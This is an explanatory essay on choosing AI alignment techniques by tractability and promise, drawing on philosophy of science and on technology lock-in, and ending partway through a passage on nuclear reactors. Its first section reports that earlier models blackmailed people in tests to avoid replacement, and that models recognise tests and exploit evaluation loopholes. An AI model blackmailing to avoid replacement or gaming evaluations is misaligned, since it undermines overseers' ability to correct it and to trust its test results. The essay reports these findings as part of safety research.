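# Tractability and Promise in the Choice of AI Alignment Techniques

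## What makes an alignment technique tractable, and what makes it promising

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, and not cause harm. In one well-known technique, developers pay people to rate a system's answers, then train the system to give answers like the ones they rated highly. In another, developers look inside a trained system for the pattern of activity that accompanies lying, and dampen it. Researchers have proposed far more techniques than they have time or money to develop, so they have to choose. They choose partly based on tractability and promise, and a technique can have one without the other. Tractability is how easily researchers can work on a technique. Promise is how well the technique could work if fully developed, especially on systems more capable than today's.

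### How developers build a language model

Most current alignment work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How developers build these models strongly affects which alignment techniques are easy.

A new model starts as a neural network with random values for its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with five more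 questions, because the text it learned from includes quiz pages, where one question follows another.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the prediction training on a much smaller set of example answers so that the model learns to respond with answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second network, which developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. For mathematics or computer code, a program can often score the answer by checking it directly.

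*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still presents this order, pretraining followed by post-training, as the standard method. But the later stages tend to repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its R1 model a small round of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the best of the model's own outputs, then reinforcement learning again.

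The tractability of a new alignment technique depends a lot on whether it fits somewhere in this sequence. RLHF fits very well. Developers can add it on top of other kinds of fine-tuning at moderate cost, which is why Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call it a "default ingredient" of language-model training. A technique that needs a different sequence can't use much of the data, code and experience that developers have built up around this one.

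### Tractability

A method's tractability depends on how much effort it takes to implement, what tools already exist for it, and how soon experiments produce results.

The first consideration is implementation effort. Suppose a researcher wants a model to admit more often that it does not know something. She could write five hundred example answers that say "I'm not sure" in the right places and fine-tune a model on them, which would take perhaps a week. Or she could design a new kind of network that attaches a probability to each of its claims, which might take a team a year before there is anything to test.

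Existing tools can matter even when an idea is simple. Two students might want to try the same new scoring rule for reinforcement learning. One works with a common type of model, so she downloads a popular training library and replaces twenty lines of code. The other works with an unusual type that the library does not support, so he spends the first three months writing software to spread the training over many chips before he can add the same twenty lines.

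A method becomes more tractable as people work on it. Jan Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI at the time, reported in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the time of ChatGPT's release, that the whole post-training sequence had taken about nine months for the GPT-3 model. By the time he wrote the post, his team could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. These gains give rise to the worry about lock-in, where leaving an established option is so difficult that users stay with it even if another would have been better. Leike warned that the time savings would not carry over indefinitely, because more capable models would at some point need different techniques, and the infrastructure for those was still being built.

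The remaining part of tractability is speed of feedback. One team might be able to test overnight whether a change to reinforcement learning makes a model flatter its users less. Another might need six weeks per attempt to test whether removing stories about villainous robots from the pretraining text has the same effect. First ideas are usually wrong, and the faster team can try twenty that fail in a month and still find one that works before the slower team gets its first result.

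The invented numbers are close to real ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the training timeline for a model with 32 billion weights, trained on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days, and the team went through them essentially once. Post-training took about nine days, during which the team ran stages several times with different settings. Comparing four settings for supervised fine-tuning took 36 hours. A comparison for preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 18 hours.

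Post-training can also be slow. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days. Researchers who study pretraining can get faster answers by experimenting on small models, as Ettinger and colleagues did with models of up to a billion weights, but the results describe a different and much weaker model. Small models also perform no better than chance on some tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, so those tests may not show a real improvement. The team had to develop a special set of measurements to get around this.

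### Promise

A researcher can estimate a technique's tractability from how many weeks the work would take and what software already exists. Promise is harder to estimate because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

A technique that works on present models may not work on more capable ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the main reason. As long as people can read what a model did and tell whether it was bad, developers can find a fault, change the training, and check again. If a system is smarter than the people overseeing it, its faults may be too subtle for them to catch, and developers can no longer correct it this way. Hubinger judged that models had not yet reached this point. The misbehaviour researchers had found was easy to detect, and models often wrote out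 their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. A technique that removes faults of this kind may not remove faults that a model hides well.

Leike, by then also at Anthropic, is more optimistic but agrees about the limits of the evidence. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how simple measures, mostly some extra training data, reduced one worrying group of behaviours to essentially zero in Anthropic's newer models. Earlier models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike also described alignment at the time as "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Models have become considerably more capable since both men wrote, so the end of easy mode may now be closer.

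Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A technique might therefore look good because the model recognised the test. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Leike reported that when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made one model more aware of tests, the model became both less aware and less misaligned. His best guess was that test awareness explained only a small part of the recent improvement.

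Researchers have two partial substitutes for the missing evidence. One is the model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether a technique finds or removes it. Hubinger expects the strongest evidence about future training methods to come from such tests. The obvious weakness is that a planted flaw may behave differently from one that develops on its own.

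The other substitute is to reason about failure modes, the conditions in which a technique has a real chance of not working. For instance, RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, so it may fail on a system far beyond human skill. Dung and Mai analyzed seven techniques and seven failure modes this way. They were especially interested in how much the techniques' failure modes overlap, because this affects the chance that every technique fails at once. If a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, it is still 0.1. The promise of a technique therefore depends partly on what else is in use, and a fairly unreliable technique may be very valuable if it fails in different conditions from the others.

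Dung and Mai's analysis is some evidence that easy methods are less promising, but not very strong evidence. They find that RLHF, its variant in which an AI system gives the feedback, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model all share five of the seven failure modes. They attribute this to a shared reliance on the standard training sequence and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. But the analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Counting failure modes also gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one.

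### Three things that "adopted" can mean

When people say that the field has "adopted" a technique, they may mean that researchers are working on it, that a company is using it in a product, or that people are relying on it for safety, so that its failure could cause harm.

A technique's tractability and promise can differ widely, as they do for debate. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers have worked on it since at least 2018, but Dung and Mai knew of nobody who had built it into a state-of-the-art language model.

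The use of RLHF in chatbots is weak evidence that anybody expects it to keep a far more capable system safe. A company that wants a helpful chatbot that does not insult its customers would use RLHF even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk. In The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), Jessica Dai argued that RLHF and its successors are almost exactly tailored to building better products. She also found it a bit too coincidental that the main directions of alignment research suit commerce so well, though one can accept her observation without sharing that suspicion.

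Other documents also give evidence of reliance. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's deployed models carried a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company relies on its training methods for safety to the extent that this conclusion rests on them. Bengio and colleagues find that no technical safeguard works reliably in all contexts, and suggest that developers may need to combine several. A developer can therefore use a method in every product and still rely on it only slightly.

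Philosophers of science make a related distinction between pursuing an idea, which means working on it, and accepting it, which means relying on it as if it were true or sufficient.

### Cheap to study, cheap to deploy

The burden a technique places on researchers is separate from the burden it places on the developer who uses it. The developer's burden is called the safety tax, and it consists of extra expense or lost performance.

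Dung and Mai treat "easy to implement" and "low safety tax" as the same thing, but a technique can have one without the other. Suppose a model writes ten drafts of every answer and a second model picks the safest. A student could build and test this in an afternoon, but a company that deployed it would pay about ten times as much to run its chatbot. Now suppose that a careful choice of pretraining text made models more honest. Finding the right text might take years of expensive experiments, but the finished model would cost no more to run than any other. Treating the two properties as the same does no harm for RLHF, which is fairly easy to implement and has a fairly low safety tax, but it would give the wrong answer in both of these cases.

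Leike divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the expense of developing an aligned model, and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the aligned model needs, when in use, to match the unaligned one. If, on a fraction *f* of its tasks, the aligned model has to make *k* attempts and keep the best, the tax is (*k* − 1) × *f*. Two attempts at every task is a tax of 100 percent, and four attempts at a tenth of tasks is 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 percent for the second case because it counts the original attempt as an extra one.) The tax can be negative if alignment training makes a model more useful.

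How large a safety tax is tolerable depends on who pays it. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. A company that uses AI systems to do alignment research could conceivably bear a much larger one. If that research would otherwise take computation worth 1 percent of the cost of developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to 11 percent. So the safety tax probably matters most for which techniques end up in products, and research cost for which techniques researchers work on.

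### The question in two parts

Does tractability drive adoption? And if it does, does it leave the field with weaker methods than it could have had?

The answer to the first question could be yes and the answer to the second no, if the easy methods happen to be good ones or if work on them leads to better ones. The first question is also hard to settle, because popular techniques have good software, but people write software for techniques that are already popular, so the correlation does not show whether the software or the popularity came first.

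In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of problems that humanity's survival may depend on. This streetlight charge takes its name from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

The opposing view is that researchers need problems on which experiments can correct them, because science usually advances by repeated experiment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes this point about science while criticising the companies' plans. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, took this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It gave up its more ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models and turned to work whose progress it could measure on stand-in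 tasks.

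## When it is reasonable to try the easier idea first

Scientists in every field have more ideas than they can test. Philosophers of science use "pursuit-worthiness" to mean how much an idea deserves research effort, whether or not there is much evidence for it yet. The debate over how much weight to give the resources the research would require goes back at least to Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also did scientific work for the US government.

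### Peirce's rule

In "How to Theorize" (*Lowell Lecture VIII*, 1903), Peirce imagined a scientist with two hypotheses, one that would take two or three days to test and another that might take a month. He advised testing the quicker one first, even if it seems a good deal less likely to be true.

Peirce's main reason for testing the easier hypothesis first was economy. Tests take money, time and energy, and a scientist who spends them on one hypothesis gives up whatever ideas the same effort could have produced elsewhere. Peirce also distrusted people's sense of how likely an untested hypothesis is, which he thought was mostly subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases, and said he would not take the time to test a man's claim that he could turn lead into gold.

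Suppose method A takes one month to try and has a 10 percent chance of success, while method B takes ten months and has a 40 percent chance. A team plans to try one and, if it fails, the other. Starting with A takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 months, because the team has a 90 percent chance of needing to try B as well. Starting with B takes an average of 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6 months. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 46 percent in either order. So the team should start with A, even though B is four times as likely to work.

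More generally, if each method has a chance *p* of success and takes *c* months, the team should start with the one that has the higher *p*/*c*. Here the ratio is 10 percentage points per month for A and 4 for B. The team should try A first even if A's chance of success were only 5 percent.

This changes if the team does not have time for both. With a deadline of ten months, a team that starts with A has nine months left, which is not enough for B. It can complete only one of the two, and B is the better choice. With a deadline of eleven months, A should go first again.

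The rule also depends on the team dropping A if it fails. Suppose researchers who have seen A fail always spend another three months trying to rescue it, without success. Starting with A then takes 1 + 0.9 × (3 + 10) = 12.7 months on average. Starting with B takes about 12.2, because in the 40 percent of cases where B works, the team never tries A. And if a team that starts with A never gives up on it, its chance of success falls from 46 percent to 10 percent.

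Peirce was writing about hypotheses, and his argument is a bit weaker for methods. A scientist who has established that one of two competing hypotheses is true has no reason to test the other, but a method that works may still be worse than an untried one. In the example, there is a 4 percent chance that both methods would work, in which case a team that starts with A will stop without learning how good B is. If A had a 90 percent chance of working tolerably well, the chance that both would work would be 36 percent.

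### Working on an idea without accepting it

Peirce did not need to worry much about how likely a hypothesis was, because he thought scientists could take one up for testing without committing themselves to anything. In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan introduced the distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it. He observed that scientists often pursue theories that are clearly less acceptable than their rivals.

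In *Scientific Promise*, a short introduction to this literature, Fischer (2026) explains that Laudan drew his distinction to solve the "problem of innovation". A new theory usually has less evidence than its established rivals because scientists have had less time to test it. If they worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory could gather the evidence it needs to compete.

The discovery that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers is a good example, which *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) discusses at length. In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess acid caused ulcers. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study seemed to show that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren worked on the bacterial theory anyway, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it.

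Fleisher argues that their choice was rational when they made it, even though most of the evidence was against their theory. One reason was that they could test the theory, and doctors would learn something from a test whatever the result. This is a strong reason to work on a theory but hardly any reason to believe it, since most testable theories are false. An idea's problems can even count in favour of working on it. Astronomers who thought that the sun went round the earth had trouble explaining why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This difficulty was evidence against their theory, but it also gave them something definite to work on, and their failure to resolve it was useful to everybody else.

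### Following the fastest progress

Laudan also held that it is always rational to pursue whichever research tradition is solving new problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more in total. His example was John Dalton's theory that matter consists of atoms. The dominant chemical theory of the time, that each element bonds more readily with some elements than with others, had a century of support, while Dalton's had serious difficulties. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists many relative weights to measure.

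Laudan's rule will appeal to anyone who wants results soon. Fischer points out that a fast-moving field tends to produce new questions quickly, and some of them will be easy. A field that has not moved for a long time has probably already answered its easy questions.

Fischer also objects that a new idea has no record of solving problems, so the first people to work on it cannot have chosen it by Laudan's rule, even though the rule was supposed to explain their choice in particular.

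Past trends also may not continue. Physicists have looked for more new particles since they found the Higgs boson in 2012, without any conclusive finds. This is a poor record by Laudan's rule, but it does not show what a larger collider would find at unexplored energies. The verdict also depends on how far back one looks, which Laudan did not specify. Particle physics looks slow if one counts only the years since 2012, but highly successful if one includes the twentieth century.

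The most important objection for the choice between easy and hard ideas is that an idea may show no progress because nobody is working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, which produced a great deal in its first decade or so, then stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 while most physicists worked on other things. It revived in the later 1950s, when more people worked on it and they found more. A physicist who had applied Laudan's rule in 1940 would have stayed away from general relativity, and so helped to keep its rate of progress low.

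The same thing could happen to an idea that is merely expensive to work on. Researchers avoid it, so it makes little progress, and the lack of progress then looks like a fault in the idea. A poor record is therefore much better evidence against an idea that many people have tried to develop than against one they have avoided.

### Looking for promise in the idea itself

In 1976 Ernan McMullin, another philosopher of science, distinguished a theory's proven fertility, which is what it has already achieved, from its untested fertility, which is its capacity to produce further research. A theory can have a lot of one and little of the other. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, and the discovery of the structure of DNA both solved long-standing problems. Hilbert's work more or less ended the research programme, while the structure of DNA suggested how genetic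 material copies itself and so started a new field.

Fischer thinks McMullin was right to look beyond past performance. But McMullin did not explain what untested fertility is or how scientists could recognise it. In Fischer's view, McMullin also separated untested fertility too sharply from past performance, which is often a useful clue to future performance.

Laurie Anne Whitt's 1992 list of "indices of theory promise" is more specific. Some are historical: whether scientists have been able to refine the theory's concepts as they used it, and whether it has come to solve more problems, or solve them more accurately. Others concern what the theory currently offers someone who wants to develop it, such as a good analogy. Ernest Rutherford compared the hydrogen atom to the solar system, with a light electron going round a heavy nucleus. Physicists understood the solar system well and could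 match its parts fairly exactly to those of the atom, but they did not yet know how far the likeness went, so they had plenty left to find out. Whitt thought such an analogy stops being a sign of promise once researchers have exhausted it.

Whitt's other main example is an experimental strategy, such as a new instrument or an assumption that makes a theory testable. Fischer finds this part of her account underdeveloped because she did not explain what makes an instrument or assumption good.

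Several of these signs of promise are also signs of tractability. An analogy lets scientists reuse methods they already understand, and a good experimental strategy gives them a next step. Easy ideas may therefore often look promising. To some extent they are, because an idea that nobody knows how to develop will not get far. But Whitt's indices are better for predicting whether work on an idea will lead somewhere than for predicting how far it will go.

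### Which practical reasons count

Some things that make research go faster are not good reasons to prefer one theory to another. Fleisher illustrates this with a scientist called Sammy, who must choose between two labs that work on different but equally viable theories. Sammy gets more done when she eats sandwiches, and one of the labs is closer to a sandwich shop.

The sandwich shop would help Sammy make discoveries, but Fleisher denies that it gives her the right kind of reason to pursue that lab's theory. As Fischer reports the argument, reasons this weak are not worth considering. If Sammy weighed them all, she would never reach a decision, and if she weighed only the sandwiches, she would give them too much importance.

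Fischer accepts this but argues that if Fleisher excludes the sandwiches because they make so little difference, then a practical matter that makes a large difference should count. Having nowhere to eat on campus, for example, might seriously reduce what researchers produce. Even then, the reason concerns the lab rather than the theory, which would be just as interesting if the canteen closed.

Ease of research can be a good reason to try an idea first. Suppose a chemist has two hypotheses, and an instrument down the corridor can test one of them this afternoon. That is a good reason to start with that hypothesis, but it does not make the hypothesis any better. A chemist in another building, with a different instrument, may have an equally good reason to start with the other one.

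Fischer applies this reasoning to experiments. He counts simplicity, speed and continuity with existing practice among the legitimate reasons for choosing an experiment, because they let scientists learn more for the same effort. He illustrates continuity with two particle colliders that competed around 1990. The Stanford Linear Collider was the first of its type, and its operators took a long time to learn how to run it well. Its rival at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was much larger but used a well-tried circular design, and it quickly outperformed the Stanford machine. Stephen Myers, an engineer in high-energy physics, concluded that the new technology was too big a leap for a machine that had to produce data on the same timescale as a traditional one.

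This supports the easier option, but only for a project that has to deliver soon. It does not show that circular colliders are better in the long run, because CERN's design benefited from decades of earlier work. Simplicity is also a weaker reason to choose one experiment over another when the two address different questions. Physicists can measure the magnetism of the electron very precisely with equipment the size of a small car. As Fischer notes, the small size does not make the measurement more worthwhile than a giant collider, which can look for things the small device cannot.

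A quick project can be attractive because it teaches people something sooner or because it leads to a publication sooner, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell which was the reason. Fischer mentions that scientists have an incentive to publish more results and spend less time making sure that each one is reproducible. This may be rational for the scientist even if it isn't good for knowledge.

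### One researcher and a whole field

Whether an idea is worth pursuing can depend on who would pursue it and for what goals. Dunja Šešelja and colleagues define it as rational for somebody to pursue something if doing so sufficiently serves a given set of goals. *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), a post on a University of Turku research blog, uses this definition as its starting point for thinking about the future of science.

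What is worth pursuing can differ between an individual and the research community. Fischer, a philosopher, can think empirical climate research is extremely worthwhile but have no reason to do it himself, because he lacks the training. By the same reasoning, a scientist whose skills and equipment suit an easy method may be right to work on it even if the field would benefit from more work on a hard one.

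It would be a problem if everyone reasoned this way and had the same skills and equipment. Fleisher supposes that in 1980 a reasonable person would have given the bacterial theory of ulcers a 15 percent chance of being true. Almost nobody was working on it. An individual doctor could have defended studying acid, but a field that puts all its effort into a theory with an 85 percent chance, and none into one with a 15 percent chance, has probably divided its effort badly. Fleisher concludes that neglect can be a reason to take up an idea, even though it is also weak evidence that the idea is false, since others may have had good reasons to ignore it.

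Suppose two teams have ten months to try the two methods from earlier, and a method that fails for one team also fails for the other. If both teams try A, they have a 10 percent chance of success between them. If both try B, they have a 40 percent chance, and if they split up, they have a 46 percent chance. With several teams, the order of attempts often matters less than making sure that somebody tries each method, although models of how groups of researchers explore show that this can be hard to arrange.

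### Doubts about ranking long-term promise

All of this assumes that scientists can form some view of which ideas are promising. Jamie Shaw argued in 2022 that for much of science they cannot. His argument, which *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes, comes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Scientists have to judge a proposal by what they currently know, but the research may overturn part of that knowledge, including the standards they used to judge the proposal. Galileo's work conflicted with much of what his contemporaries accepted, and by their standards it did not deserve much effort. If the right standards are the ones that exist after the research, people can tell only in retrospect whether the research was worth doing.

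Shaw concluded that scientists may treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. He limited this conclusion to what he called luxury science, which has no practical deadline, and excluded urgent science, such as work on a vaccine during a pandemic. He cited studies that compare reviewers' scores for papers and proposals with later outcomes, such as citations. He took them to show that reviewers can predict success to some degree over periods of less than five years, but not over longer ones.

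Fischer replies that foundational research has deadlines too. If a project takes too long to produce anything, ambitious researchers will leave, and the project may end without delivering its results. Particle physicists worry that if no new collider follows the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiments to train on. Fischer also doubts that deadlines explain why urgent research is more predictable. It may be more predictable because it responds to a clearly defined need, which lets people break the work into steps and check each one.

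This is a good objection to Shaw's way of dividing up science, but it does little to answer his doubt about prediction. Fischer shows that foundational researchers need to choose between projects in good time, but they may still lack a reliable way to do so. The evidence about reviewers' scores is still a reason for caution, though citations are a rather crude measure of whether research was worthwhile.

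The Turku post replies differently, arguing that people can plan without predicting results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but scientists can reasonably expect to find out from the large fusion experiments, which is enough to justify running them. This reply works best for ideas that somebody already knows how to test. If an idea needs years of development before anyone can test it, people may not know whether they will get an answer either.

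### Weighing costs against benefits

Fischer uses a simple formula to bring cost and promise together. The pursuit-worthiness of a research project *R* is

PW(*R*) = EEG(*R*) − C(*R*),

where C is the cost and EEG is the expected epistemic gain, or the amount of knowledge that the project will produce on average. To find the expected gain of an experiment, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A project can therefore do well without being likely to confirm anybody's favourite theory. Before 2012, physicists had strong theoretical arguments that if the Large Hadron Collider did not find the Higgs boson, it would have to find something else new, so they expected to learn a lot either way.

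Usually nobody can do the calculation, because knowledge and money have no common unit and people cannot list all the outcomes in advance. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, for example, discovered the cosmic background radiation because they could not get rid of noise in their antenna. The formula is still useful for easy comparisons. If two projects have the same expected gain, scientists should choose the cheaper one, and if they cost the same, the one with the higher expected gain.

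This has an odd consequence for Shaw's view. If all long-term projects were equally promising, they would still differ in cost, so scientists should pick the cheapest rather than choose by taste. Peirce's distrust of likelihoods led him to a similar conclusion. But even when scientists can't tell which of two projects is better, one may be far better than the other, and a field that always picks the cheaper one might never find out. Duerr and Fischer point out that the economic approach also supports spreading the risk over several projects.

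Duerr and Fischer's own "virtue-economic" account replaces the unknown quantities with features of theories that scientists can discuss. The benefits of pursuing an idea are the virtues that the resulting theory could have, such as accuracy and the power to explain many different things. Scientists weigh these benefits against the mental effort of developing the idea. Simplicity, familiarity, useful analogies and a clear plan for the work reduce that effort. These are mostly what makes an idea tractable, which is also the word Duerr and Fischer use.

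The evaluator then has to weigh the virtues against each other by judgement. To stop this from being arbitrary, Duerr and Fischer ask evaluators to compare their ranking of the virtues with the theories they most admire and their general views about science, and to adjust all three until they fit together. Careful people may still disagree. Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but only Einstein thought that it fitted badly with the rest of physics.

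Duerr and Fischer's evaluator is an ideal scientist who has access to all the relevant knowledge of the time and cares only about the aims of science. Real scientists also have to think about salaries and whether they can get time on a machine, and Duerr and Fischer leave these practical concerns for later work. Their account is therefore better at explaining what people disagree about than at settling the disagreement. It gives no way to choose between an idea with modest prospects that needs few resources and one with much better prospects that needs many. Fischer acknowledges that choices like this are the difficult ones.

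### What ease can and cannot justify

Duerr and Fischer hold that a simple or familiar idea takes less effort to work on, whether or not it is true. Physicists can learn a lot from studying the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, although they know that it misrepresents real magnets.

Dalton did something similar when he worked out the weights of atoms. He could measure how much oxygen combined with a given amount of hydrogen, but not how many atoms of each were involved, so he assumed that compounds are as simple as possible. He therefore gave water one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom instead of two, and his weight for oxygen came out at roughly half the correct value. The assumption was reasonable to work with because he could not have started without something like it. But it would have been a mistake to rely on it for the composition of water just because it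 had been useful.

One good reason to try method A before method B is that A takes only a month to develop. If A then passes its first trial, people have some evidence that it works. Whether they should rely on it depends on how good that evidence is for the conditions in which they want to use it. A's quick development adds nothing to this evidence and does not reduce the damage if A fails. The team that developed A would lose a month of work, but people who rely on it can lose whatever they were trusting it to protect.

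## Nuclear reactors and typewriter keyboards: how technologies get locked in

Peirce's advice to try the easier method first suits a team that can drop the method if it disappoints. Dropping it is harder once other people have learned to use it, written software for it and built on it. Economists say an option has increasing returns when each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter. In the 1980s, some economists began to argue that increasing returns can leave a whole market with a worse technology than it could have had.

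### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur first set out the standard model of lock-in in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years because increasing returns seemed rare and not quite economics. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

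In the model, A and B are new technologies that both improve on an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Each person must immediately pick A or B, and then keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, but a person benefits only from the adopters who came before them.

Suppose some people value technology A at 10 and B at 8, the others value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value.

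| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + earlier adopters of A | 8 + earlier adopters of B |
| Person who prefers B | 8 + earlier adopters of A | 10 + earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. But if A gets more than 2 adopters ahead, its extra adopters outweigh the 2 points that a B-lover gives up by choosing it. From then on everyone chooses A, which widens its lead. The same happens with B if it gets more than 2 ahead.

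Until one side gets that far, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. There is a 25 percent chance that the first three people all have the same taste, which locks in one technology immediately. Lock-in takes nine people on average, and the chance that it still hasn't happened after 21 people is below 6 percent. An observer can therefore be confident that one technology will take the whole market, but cannot predict which, because that depends on whose machine happened to wear out first. This is an example of path dependence, in which a present outcome depends on the order of earlier, possibly accidental, events.

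In this version it hardly matters which technology wins, because A and B are equally good overall. Now suppose each earlier adopter adds 2 to the value of B but still only 1 to the value of A. B usually wins, but A still takes the whole market one time in five. If the first three people all prefer A, for example, a B-lover who arrives fourth gets 11 from A and only 10 from B, so she chooses A, and so does everyone after her. A B-lover who arrives after a hundred people have chosen A gets 108 from it, but she would have got 210 from B if those hundred people had chosen B instead.

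The subsidy needed to change course also grows steadily as more people choose A. When only three people had chosen A, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would have persuaded the next B-lover to choose B. After a hundred had, it would take more than 98 points.

Not every technology gets locked in. If earlier adopters don't affect later choices, people follow their tastes and the market splits about evenly. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, the market also ends up shared. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once engineers have used up the best dam sites. Even with increasing returns, both technologies can survive if the improvements level off early enough.

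Increasing returns have several causes. Arthur emphasises learning, as when engineers improved supersonic aircraft rapidly after some experience of flying them. Another cause is compatibility, which *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates with railway gauge. A gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too. Computer hardware and software can have a similar effect.

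### How people might escape

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis discuss a simpler example from the published version of Arthur's paper. In this example, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and B is worth only 4. But B improves faster as more people adopt it, and it is the better choice for everybody if more than thirty people do. The first person picks A, which gives everyone who follows even more reason to pick it. The worse technology wins because each person compares only what A and B are worth at the time, and luck plays no part. A researcher who picks whichever method will give results this year is doing roughly the same thing.

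The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that real people are so short-sighted. If everyone knows how the two technologies will develop, and early adopters share in the later improvements, they can all choose B from the start. If only a few people know, they can profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine A and B as two towns that compete for firms, each with a single landowner. The landowner can offer cheap rents to the first firms and recover the money from later ones. If a hundred firms are coming, the owner of town B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such offers, and the owner of town A only 1,450. So B has the advantage, even though A is more attractive to the first firm.

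Their main real example is the video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. It used a larger cassette and could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and customers wanted to tape whole films and football games. This is good evidence that a head start is not always decisive. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, because most households did not yet own a recorder and so had nothing to replace.

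The argument about owners is also weaker for technologies that nobody owns, which are the ones Arthur had in mind. Most research methods are like this. A researcher who spends five years making a difficult method practical and then publishes it cannot charge the people who use it. A funder who cares about the whole field could pay for those five years, much as Arthur suggested that governments might support promising but unpopular technologies. But the funder would first have to work out which unpopular methods were promising.

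### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs something to carry away its heat and, in most designs, a material to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s engineers were also developing several other types. Canada worked on reactors that use heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms contain an extra neutron. Britain and France worked on gas-cooled reactors that use graphite to slow the neutrons. Both types could run on natural uranium, while light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which is expensive to make.

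Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate mainly because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light-water reactors suited submarines because they are compact. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but had so much trouble with it that they replaced it with a light-water one. Compactness matters much less in a power station on land, but the United States wanted civilian nuclear power quickly, and light water was the type its engineers knew best. The Navy's reactor group, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, also directed the development of the reactor for the country's first full-scale civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

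Public money helped turn this lead into an industry. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, accounted for about 20 percent of federal research and development spending just after the war and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 percent of the commission's research and development spending went on power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act also subsidised the industry by limiting what companies would have to pay after an accident. The department estimates that by 2005 this subsidy was worth at least as much as everything the commission had spent on research into civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the value highly uncertain.

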